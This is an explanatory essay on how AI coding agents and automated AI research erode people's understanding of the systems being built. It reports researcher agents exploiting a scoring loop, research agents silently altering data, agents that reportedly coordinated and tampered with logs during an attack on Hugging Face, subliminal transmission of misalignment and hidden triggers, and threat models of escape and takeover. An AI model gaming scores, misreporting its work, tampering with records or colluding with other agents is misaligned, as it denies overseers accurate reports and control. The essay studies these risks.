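Bodkin and colleagues cite the 1996 research as showing that people who see themselves as accountable verify more, so they expect that questioning staff about their work would improve understanding. The pilots' results support this only if the questioning changes how responsible people feel. A company can easily put one person's name on every merged change, but the experiment suggests that this would do little by itself. Requiring people to explain their work in conversation may have more effect, though the experiment can't confirm that.

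### Knowledge of a particular system

A skilled and careful programmer who joins a new company still doesn't know why its code looks the way it does. Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this knowledge, which he called a theory, is the main product of programming, and that the code and documentation are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world task, justify the way it is written, and work out how best to change it when the task changes.

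In Naur's main example, group A had written a compiler, and group B had to extend it for a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B was highly motivated and had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. It still proposed several major additions that would have bypassed the compiler's structure and ruined its simplicity. Each time, group A saw the problem instantly and suggested a simple solution that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

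In another of Naur's cases, programmers who had worked for years on a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories found faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. Others who had full documentation and guidance regularly got stuck on problems that these programmers could easily solve. The two cases, which come from the experience of Naur and his contacts, show that good documentation may not be enough, though they can't show how common this is.

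Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when someone wants to change it and nobody can do so intelligently. Coding agents may remove this warning sign. If an agent can make the change and get the tests to pass, a team can keep developing a program that no person understands, and may not realize this until an agent's change fails in a way the other agents can't fix.

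Perhaps agents could hold the theory instead. Naur thought that only people could have it and that it couldn't be rebuilt from documents alone, but today's agents make his view hard to accept as it stands. An agent can read a large codebase and its history quickly, and Claude had to understand an unfamiliar failure well to diagnose the crashing training jobs at Anthropic. If an agent can explain a program, justify its design and extend it well, it seems to have most of what Naur described.

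But an agent that did not write the code, or no longer has the record of writing it, may give a plausible but wrong reason for a design choice. And knowledge that only agents have doesn't help a person judge the agents' work unless the person can get it from them and check it. Checking it takes some independent knowledge of the system, which the team has lost.

### Drift that single changes don't reveal

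Naur also noticed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the correct behavior. Some fit the theory of the program and others are patches that work against it, and only someone who has the theory can tell them apart. Casserini and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to coding agents in *Beyond the 'Diff'*. They call the gradual departure from a system's intended design "agentic entropy", and argue that reviewers won't detect it by reading one diff (the display of old and new code) after another.

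In their example, a web application has a rule that all database access must go through one part of the code. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by storing recent results in memory. The agent does so, but fetches the data directly from the database because that is faster. The tests pass, the catalogue loads more quickly, and the diff shows only a new import and one query. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object. But if the team later adds a security check to the part of the code that is supposed to handle all database access, this query will skip it.

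Agents can also remove code that looks pointless but has a purpose nobody wrote down. Casserini and colleagues mention delay loops and apparently redundant checks that protect old systems against rare timing failures. Removing one may cause no trouble in testing and then break the program months later.

This kind of drift could also affect how a company trains its models. In the training filter example, a second agent might notice that the dataset contains surprisingly few programs from certain projects and add a rule that shows the remaining ones to the model more often. If the score rises again, each pull request will have a sensible description and a good result, but the second rule will partly hide the damage from the first. After several more changes like this, nobody could say what mix of programs the model is learning from, even if someone had read every change.

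Casserini and colleagues expect a feedback loop in which drift makes the code harder to understand, so people know it less well and notice less of the next drift. Their paper supports this with an argument and an invented example, not measurements. Human teams have always let their code drift too, but agents make changes faster and may see only part of the system at a time.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) examines cases in which agents made two changes in a row, the first altered how a function handles its inputs or errors, and the second failed its tests. According to an AI judge, the second change left this drift in place in 85.9% of cases. In 20.6%, the drift persisted and was directly connected to the failing test. Most of the other failures have no known cause. The researchers suspect that drift would build up over longer sequences, but they tested only two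 changes.

### What staff at Anthropic and OpenAI report

No published study measures how well people inside the leading AI companies still understand their systems. The evidence is mostly testimony, along with a few records of how people work. The most detailed account, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts.

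Several interviewees worried about losing the knowledge they used to pick up while doing the work themselves. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of documents and code that don't help solve it, "but this entire time you're building a model of how the system works." Claude finds the problem without that reading, so the engineer builds less of that model. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it from memory, but now has to ask AI.

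People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude may wear those skills away, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One employee worried much more about losing the ability to use AI safely for important work than about losing the ability to do the work alone. A senior engineer felt fairly safe because of years of coding "the hard way", but thought that someone early in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. Some engineers now occasionally solve a problem by hand even when they know Claude could do it. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators run the process manually for a short period in each shift.

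Others weren't worried. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another admitted to getting worse at software engineering but expected the skills to return if needed. One rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will go back to how it was. That may be right about writing code, but a supervisor still has to recognise bad code. The experiment with Trio suggests that people learn to do this partly by fixing their own mistakes.

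Over half of the surveyed staff used Claude every day for debugging, the skill that suffered most in the experiment. But 42% had Claude explain code to them every day, a habit similar to those associated with higher quiz scores. The survey can't show which effect was stronger.

The study has clear limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Respondents volunteered, their answers were not anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people who replied. They worked for the company that sells the tool, which might have made them too positive, although it also makes their worries somewhat more credible. The study is also old for this field, and people at Anthropic have since handed over far more of their work. At the time, more than half of the respondents said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of it, though transcripts show that the average number of messages from the person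 in each session had already fallen from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025.

Developers more generally seem to have noticed similar changes. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, a survey from November 2026, developers said that with AI they less often read documentation, stepped through code to see how it runs, or talked problems through with colleagues. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. If they remember correctly, they still fix the bugs but skip much of the work that used to teach them about the code.

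The statements from OpenAI are more dramatic but come from individuals. Daniel Selsam, the researcher who barely looks at raw code, wrote that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models drive. He added, as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that staff at all levels increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". The researcher known as roon no longer writes code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*, roon expects many developers to admit soon that they don't fully understand the code they submit. Roon thinks this lack of understanding will cause failures that are harder to debug than usual, but that people will still get them fixed.

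Roon's optimism is plausible for failures that cause a crash, but less convincing for a flaw like the one in the training filter, which nobody would try to fix because nothing appears to be broken. Both researchers posted their own impressions publicly, and people who post about such changes may feel them more strongly than their colleagues do.

Besides this testimony, OpenAI has recorded a drop in the number of questions researchers post in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. The drop is consistent with falling attendance at office hours and the growing use of agents for technical help. At Anthropic, one employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now go to Claude.

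This needn't mean that people learn less. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad to get fewer questions from junior colleagues, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. But Naur thought that new programmers acquire the theory of a system by working closely with people who already have it. If he was right, good answers from an agent may help a new employee finish the task without teaching them why the team built the system as it did. Fewer questions in a help channel can't show whether this is happening.

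### The comparison with compilers

Several Anthropic engineers compared the move to agents with the move to higher-level languages, when almost everyone stopped reading the compiler's output. One was glad to have learned to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data that newer languages handle automatically, but now cared only about what the code makes possible. If English is the next programming language, losing touch with code might do as little harm as losing touch with compiler output did.

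Another engineer replied that engineers lost knowledge in the earlier change too, and that most no longer deeply understand how programs use memory. People could accept that loss because compilers have properties that agents mostly lack.

Compilers are reliable enough that checking their output is almost always a waste of time. Agents are not yet that reliable, and people still often have to step in on their longer tasks. Small error rates add up over many changes. If one change in a hundred contained a design flaw that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such flaw after 100 changes would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the rate were one in a million, the chance would be about 0.01%. But agents are improving quickly, so an argument for checking their work based only on their reliability may not hold for long.

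A more lasting difference is that no rules define what a request in English means, as they do for each statement in a programming language. A compiler can rearrange the instructions as long as the program still behaves as the language's rules require, so programmers who understand their source code know what the program should do. If it does something else, they can prove that the compiler is wrong. But many filters would satisfy the request "Remove near-copies from the training text", including the 200-word filter and one that compares whole documents, and each would produce a different model. The same agent might write a different filter if someone asked again. Even an agent that never made a technical mistake would still have to choose one.

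When programmers stopped reading machine instructions, they kept the source code, which was a complete description of the program in a form they could read. People who stop reading the source code keep only their request, the agent's summary and the test results, and these don't fully determine what the program does. If a team writes an exact specification and a test for every rule in it, the agent has few choices left, and its work resembles compiling. But writing such a specification requires much of the thinking that a builder used to do, and somebody has to know the system well enough to do it.

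Compilers and agents also differ in who can fix their errors. A compiler has maintainers who know its design, and thousands of programmers may rely on the same version. When one of them finds a bug, the maintainers can fix it for everyone. Programmers who never look at machine instructions therefore depend on people who do. An agent's bad design choice is usually in only one company's code. The agent's developer can train a better model, but can't know what this filter was supposed to keep.

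That leaves the people who used the agent. Bodkin and colleagues hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did. This is reasonable, because nobody else knows what the work was for. In the case of the training filter, though, that person is the supervisor, who read only a one-page summary.

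## What changes when AI systems improve their successors

The supervisor who approved the flawed training filter after reading a one-page summary made a mistake about one model, but the mistake can spread if that model helps build the next one. This is the main difference between AI self-improvement and ordinary automation. A factory that automates its assembly line makes cars faster, but the cars don't build the next assembly line. An AI model may write the training code for its successor, and it may also review that code, write the tests and judge the results.

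Other technologies have had feedback loops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI may be different because AI systems could do a growing share of the work, so each improvement would speed up more of the next round. A company can also put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips can take years of construction and manufacturing. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some of the people automating AI research share its concerns.

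### An illustrative model of shrinking understanding

Suppose that in each round, the work behind the newest model (its code, data, experiments and design choices) doubles, while the amount of it that people understand grows by 20%. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that people understood everything at the start.

| Round | Work behind the newest model | Work people understand | Share understood |
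|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.44 | 36% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.73 | 22% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.07 | 13% |

After *n* rounds, people understand a fraction (1.2/2)ⁿ = 0.6ⁿ of the work. In absolute terms, they understand about twice as much after four rounds as they did at the start, so a team could feel that it was learning quickly while it lost track of most of what it was building.

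If people learn at a fixed pace, faster rounds leave them understanding a smaller share of the work. Suppose the first round takes six months, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and people's understanding grows by 20% every six months. After four rounds, which take just over 11 months, people understand about 9% of the work.

More generally, if output grows by a factor *g* each round and understanding by a factor *u*, the share understood after *n* rounds is (*u*/*g*)ⁿ. If output doubles each round and AI help makes understanding double too, the share stays constant. If understanding grows by 80% per round instead, the share is still 66% after four rounds.

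People disagree about whether AI can make understanding grow as fast as output. Agents can explain code on request, but people still need to know enough to check the explanations.

The model also counts all work as equally important to understand. A company might manage if its people understood only the most important 13% of the work, or if newer code had made much of the rest irrelevant, but they would need some knowledge of the whole to choose which part to understand.

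### How a flaw passes from one model to the next

A flaw can pass from one model to the next without any deception. The flawed filter leaves few programs from certain projects in the next model's training data, so that model is worse at writing similar ones. If the company then asks this model to produce training data for its successor, it will probably write few such programs, or write them badly, and the gap in the data will grow. If the model also writes the training code, it may reuse the filter because the existing code is the obvious example to follow.

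An older model can also affect its successor through reward signals. In reinforcement learning, a scoring program often decides which attempts to reward. If the older model writes that program and leaves a loophole, the successor can learn to exploit it, and training will strengthen the habit because it raises the score. A good evaluation could reveal the problem, but if the older model also writes the evaluation, it may leave out the kinds of program it knows little about, and the successor will pass despite the problem.

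Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which act on aims their developers didn't intend, could "poison" the development of their successors. Anthropic describes a more gradual possibility, in which misbehaviour that is rare in today's models becomes more common and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models.

Flaws don't necessarily grow, because new data, new code and human review all dilute old mistakes. People will also usually investigate a flaw that lowers a model's score, so the flaws most likely to survive are those that leave the score unchanged or raise it, as the filter did.

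### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing anything suspicious from the data an older model produces may not stop a newer model trained on that data from inheriting the older one's traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, had it generate data unrelated to that trait, filtered the data and trained a "student" model on what was left. The student could still pick up the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning.

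In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it generate only number sequences. A student model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on those numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction showed no such change.

The researchers then used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate in the control groups. In another version, the researchers trained the student on the teacher's reasoning about school mathematics problems, after removing every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment. About 8% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared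 with less than 1% for controls.

Putting the same numbers into a model's prompt had no effect, which suggests that even another model reading the data wouldn't pick up the trait. The researchers also proved a theorem that may explain part of the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with identical numbers inside them, and one small training step changes the teacher's numbers by Δ_T. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data at all, its own change Δ_S satisfies

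Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

So the student doesn't move away from the teacher's new trait and, except in rare cases, moves towards it. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its strength.

The theorem requires a shared starting point, and in the language model experiments the effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same or closely matched base models. A successor trained from scratch would therefore probably not inherit traits in this way. But training from scratch is slow, and Chan, Winter and colleagues note that companies could avoid the delay by repeatedly improving one model through further training, which would keep the older and newer versions on the same base.

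Later research has both extended and weakened these results. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge as a limit that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried more complex ones in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A hidden rule of this kind could make a model misbehave only in situations that its tests don't cover.

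In another of their experiments, the teacher cheated in every game of chess against a program it could not beat fairly. The student trained only on numbers from that teacher, and its rate of attempted cheating rose from 10.9% to 58.3%.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own numbers unchanged. In their tests on small open models, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the data. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training, but in only 13% without instructions. The starting rate was about 9%.

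The later *Beyond Owls* doesn't answer this objection, because all of its successful students used LoRA. Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT students through OpenAI's public service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which method it uses. However, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment also passes to a student that trains on its own answers under the guidance of a misaligned teacher, and that filtering those answers didn't prevent it.

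Each of these experiments covered one step from teacher to student, and Dubiński and colleagues found that students always acquired a weaker version of the trait or skill. If that held over several generations, traits that nobody rewarded would fade. The evidence shows that clean-looking data from a misaligned model can be unsafe, so a company needs to know which model produced its data. Whether misalignment is building up inside the leading companies' models has not been shown.

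### Agents that carry out whole research projects

These risks grow as people leave more of the research to AI. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that carries out a whole research project. It proposes ideas and discards any that are too close to published work. It then writes code, runs experiments, keeps notes, makes graphs, writes a paper and reviews it.

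The team sent three of its papers to a workshop at a major AI conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

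People didn't edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the system didn't show that it could tell its good ideas from its bad ones. Its common failures included shallow ideas, faulty code and invented references. Newer models wrote better papers, according to the system's own automated reviewer.

That AI reviewer's decisions on papers from 2025 matched the conference's about as well as one group of human reviewers matches another, with 66% accuracy after adjusting for the mix of accepted and rejected papers. But it made different mistakes. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for people in an earlier experiment at another conference. People were more likely to reject good papers. A lenient reviewer does little harm when it ranks drafts for people to read, but if it decided which results the next model would build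 on, it would let through many more bad ones.

Reading the finished papers may not help people much either. For *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave an invented research problem to a later version of The AI Scientist and to another open-source system, Agent Laboratory. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four tests for its method from a list of 20, more than 80% of its choices were among the first four listed. The AI Scientist tended to choose easier tests when it could see the best existing scores. Both systems sometimes created artificial data or used only part of the data they received, without mentioning it in the paper. They also tended to choose results that did well on the final test data, which makes lucky results look real.

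Luo and colleagues then built an AI auditor to look for such faults. It was right 53.7% of the time when given only the finished paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the code and full logs. The agents at leading companies may do more careful research than these open-source systems, but a supervisor who reads only a summary has less information than the auditor had from the paper alone.

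### What Anthropic's agents achieved in April 2026

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment that used stronger agents to study whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. This problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, and two researchers recovered 23%.

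For example, suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% after training on correct answers. A method that reached 64.6% would recover 23% of the gap, and one that reached 79.4% would recover 97%.

The two researchers spent their week tuning four existing methods. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, each agent cost about $22 an hour. Few companies could hire a skilled researcher at that rate. The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favours the agents, because they had far more working hours and could build on the researchers' versions of the existing methods.

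People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and they gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, made slower progress and reached a lower final score.

The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score each time, and they found several ways to exploit this. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best by luck. Some changed a single answer and worked out the correct one from whether the score rose. On coding problems, some ran the programs to see which worked, so they no longer needed the weak model. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

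The winning method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it, so cheating alone doesn't explain the 97%. Another good method failed on the coding problems. A third had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but when the researchers tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the range of chance. They suspect that their setup was at fault, and they didn't report a production test of the winning method. It is therefore unclear how much of the agents' work would carry over to the models that Anthropic releases.

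The researchers could still follow what the agents had found, and checking a method took them far less time than inventing one would have. In the illustrative model above, this would make understanding grow quickly. But the researchers expect agents to eventually produce methods that are hard to verify if companies reward them only for results. This is more serious because the agents were developing ways to supervise stronger models. If companies use such methods, earlier models will have helped build the checks on later ones.

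### From lost understanding to catastrophe

The argument that lost understanding could end in catastrophe has five steps:

1. AI systems will do nearly all AI R&D.
2. AI progress will then become much faster.
3. People will understand less and less of how the newest systems came about.
4. Some of those systems will be misaligned, and the remaining checks will miss it.
5. Those systems will be able to do catastrophic harm before anyone can stop them.

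Suppose, for illustration, that each step had an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it. The whole argument would then have a 33% chance of being true. At 50% per step, it would have a 3% chance. People who find every step fairly plausible can therefore still disagree widely about the conclusion. Catastrophe could also happen in other ways. For example, a few people who control the most capable systems could use them to seize power, even if the systems do exactly what those people tell them to do.

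**Will AI do nearly all the research?** The trend towards automated research is strong, and Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The main objection is that judgement may be much harder to automate than execution. Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues in the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. On this view, AI could make its successors much faster and more efficient without replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community, and "recursive self-improvement" could mean little more than an automated search for better settings.

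Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental and that research taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then learns. But even if AI's lack of this skill slows it down and research isn't fully automated, people could still end up with a poor grasp of what AI has built. If they keep only the small share of work that involves setting directions, each of them will steer far more research than before and know less about any one part of it.

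**Will progress become much faster?** METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which suggests that it can. Whether a much larger acceleration follows depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, this growth outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down.

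Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues, estimate that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But the historical data behind these estimates are limited, and several things could slow progress.

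Computing power may be the most important factor. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause such an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, but it might if small experiments predict large-scale results well. The method that worked on small models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4 is a small piece of evidence that experiments do have to grow. Large training runs can also take three months or more, and in fields such as biology, AI may have to wait for slow real-world experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible, but that productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed to start one.

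Much of the evidence in earlier sections suggests that people's understanding will fall behind, but none of it measures understanding directly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that AI research could produce results that are harder for people to follow, for example because they use new mathematics. The best counterargument is that people may need to understand less if AI becomes more reliable. In the illustrative model, output grows sixteenfold in four rounds. If the rate of serious mistakes fell to a sixteenth over those rounds, the number of serious mistakes would stay the same.

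Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes giving the same result each time and coping with small changes. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. People can safely hand over tasks only in the first case. The same number of mistakes could become more dangerous if each decision affected a more powerful model.

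**Will misaligned systems get past the checks?** Current systems sometimes misbehave in ways their developers don't expect. OpenAI had meant the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face to work separately on security tests. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This coordination undermines the assumption that separate agents will act as independent checks on one another, though misbehaviour in a security test doesn't prove that a model has lasting aims of its own or would try to pass them on to its successors.

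AI could also improve the checks. Agents can work on safety research around the clock, and Anthropic thinks sufficiently capable and well-aligned models might find solutions that people haven't, or be wise enough to halt development. But progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capabilities. A model that hides its misbehaviour can look like one that has stopped misbehaving, so agents working towards a safety score may raise the score by more than they improve safety.

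**Could such systems do catastrophic harm before anyone stopped them?** Chan, Winter and colleagues think systems that escape their developers' computers might form lasting networks that are hard to contain, and that the outcomes could be as extreme as human extinction. This step has the least direct evidence. OpenAI stopped its agents in July, but only after they had done damage.

Narayanan's case for gradual change applies most directly when AI systems improve their successors. Past technologies such as electricity took decades to transform the economy because people had to reorganise factories, training and laws around them. Narayanan expects the same of AI because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A superintelligent system would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. AI would gain control of companies or governments only if people gave it control,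 which Narayanan thinks policy can and should prevent.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a breakthrough in one laboratory would change the whole economy within months. It is a weaker argument against sudden harm, because destruction can require less cooperation than useful work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to reorganise a factory. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Whatever delays AI's benefits could also delay defences.

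Narayanan also worries about lost understanding, and argues that people should resist treating agents as black boxes because they will gradually lose control if they do. Narayanan and the writers who fear an intelligence explosion disagree about how fast AI will change the world but agree that people should keep understanding what it does.

### What 25 researchers thought in 2025

Many AI researchers took these risks seriously before agents did most of the coding. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that development would outpace people's ability to understand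 or control it.

They were less sure that explosive progress would follow. Sixteen expressed doubts on technical grounds, and 11 mentioned limits on computing power. At least 11 of the 25 must therefore have considered automation a severe risk while doubting that it would lead to explosive progress. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

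Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen recent progress at first hand and said they discussed these scenarios regularly at work. Both groups also had reasons besides the evidence for their views. Sceptics said that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate, and one PhD student said that raising the subject at a university could make a person look like a crackpot.

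The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some participants through their own contacts and other participants, and looked for a range of opinions. One author did the main analysis, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of how researchers would judge the systems of late 2026.

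The interviews also covered who would get to use models that can do AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep these models for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. A researcher at a nonprofit called this secrecy a big risk factor, because people outside the companies would know less about what was happening.

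## Using AI to help people understand AI-made work

If AI produces more work than people can read, it might also help them understand that work. There is good reason to hope so, because AI-made work could be easier to examine than human work.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that logs, written reasoning and continuous monitoring make agents easier to audit than people. They also point to an agent's activations, the numbers inside the model that change as it works, as a record that no human colleague could provide. They expect automation to speed up work on AI oversight tools, which could check some things better or more cheaply than people do.

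A supervisor can question an agent at any time and repeat a question 20 times. The supervisor can also restart a copy of the agent from just before it chose the flawed 200-word rule for the training filter, change one instruction, and see whether it makes the same choice. A second agent could group the thousands of deleted files by what they have in common and report that most begin with the same licence notice. With that help, a supervisor might find in minutes a problem that a careful reviewer could miss after reading all the code.

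All this depends on how accurate the explanations are. Agents' reports leave things out, and chains of thought are becoming less reliable evidence. It also depends on what people want to learn from AI, because knowing that a piece of work is correct is different from knowing why. A recent result in theoretical computer science shows how large that difference can be.

### How people came to understand an AI-made proof

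The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method that students learn takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and nobody had lowered the exponent in decades of work. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Researchers hypothesized that no method could beat these exponents, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with methods that have exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

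Claude found the algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model developed the algorithm instead, in one long session with no human input. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, even if the new method has no extra overhead, so the result matters mainly for what people can learn from it.

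Both problems depend on multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers, when only some entries of the product are needed. Claude's algorithm takes a known method for computing every entry and skips the operations used only for the unneeded ones. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. They could now explain that the approach works with an identity Schönhage found in 1981 because of the identity's particular structure. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one of Claude's steps with known results, and used Claude to help check details.

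Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, then used a swarm of AI agents to look for a simpler argument. Their version rests on an identity that anyone with school algebra can check. Suppose the wanted entry is *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. Set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂, and let *j* run from 1 to 3. Then, whatever the values of *x* and *y*,

Σⱼ [(*x*₁ + *p*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ) + (*x*₂ − *p*ⱼ)*y*ⱼ] − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃) = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂

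Each square bracket multiplies out to (*x*₁ + *x*₂)*y*ⱼ + *x*₁*q*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ. Over the three values of *j*, the first terms cancel the product after the minus sign, and the second terms add up to zero because the *q*s do.

On its own, this takes seven multiplications to do the work of two, but a clever choice of *x* and *y* lets many entries share the six products in the brackets. Each wanted entry then needs only one multiplication of its own, plus its share of a small set of common products. The algorithm does this at every level of a larger calculation, so the savings compound.

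The original explanation of this part of the algorithm took about 18 pages, and Karingula and Lovett's takes 7. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had explained a different 3SUM algorithm in about 5 pages, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. They used the same approach to refute a related hypothesis, about sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open. They argue that conceptual understanding and better exposition may now matter more than small improvements.

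Chan, Itakura and colleagues also mention an AI-generated solution posted on a website. It appears to use the same idea as theirs but has no human-written explanation. Because a computer has verified it, anyone can know that it is correct. To learn why, or to use the idea on another problem, someone has to work the idea out from the formal proof.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned about losing this kind of understanding. The declaration came out on September 11, three days after OpenAI announced that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The medallists said that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding and insight (*Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*,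 The Straits Times).

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with their objections. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces. When people wrote all of AI companies' code, knowledge of it was likewise spread over many people.

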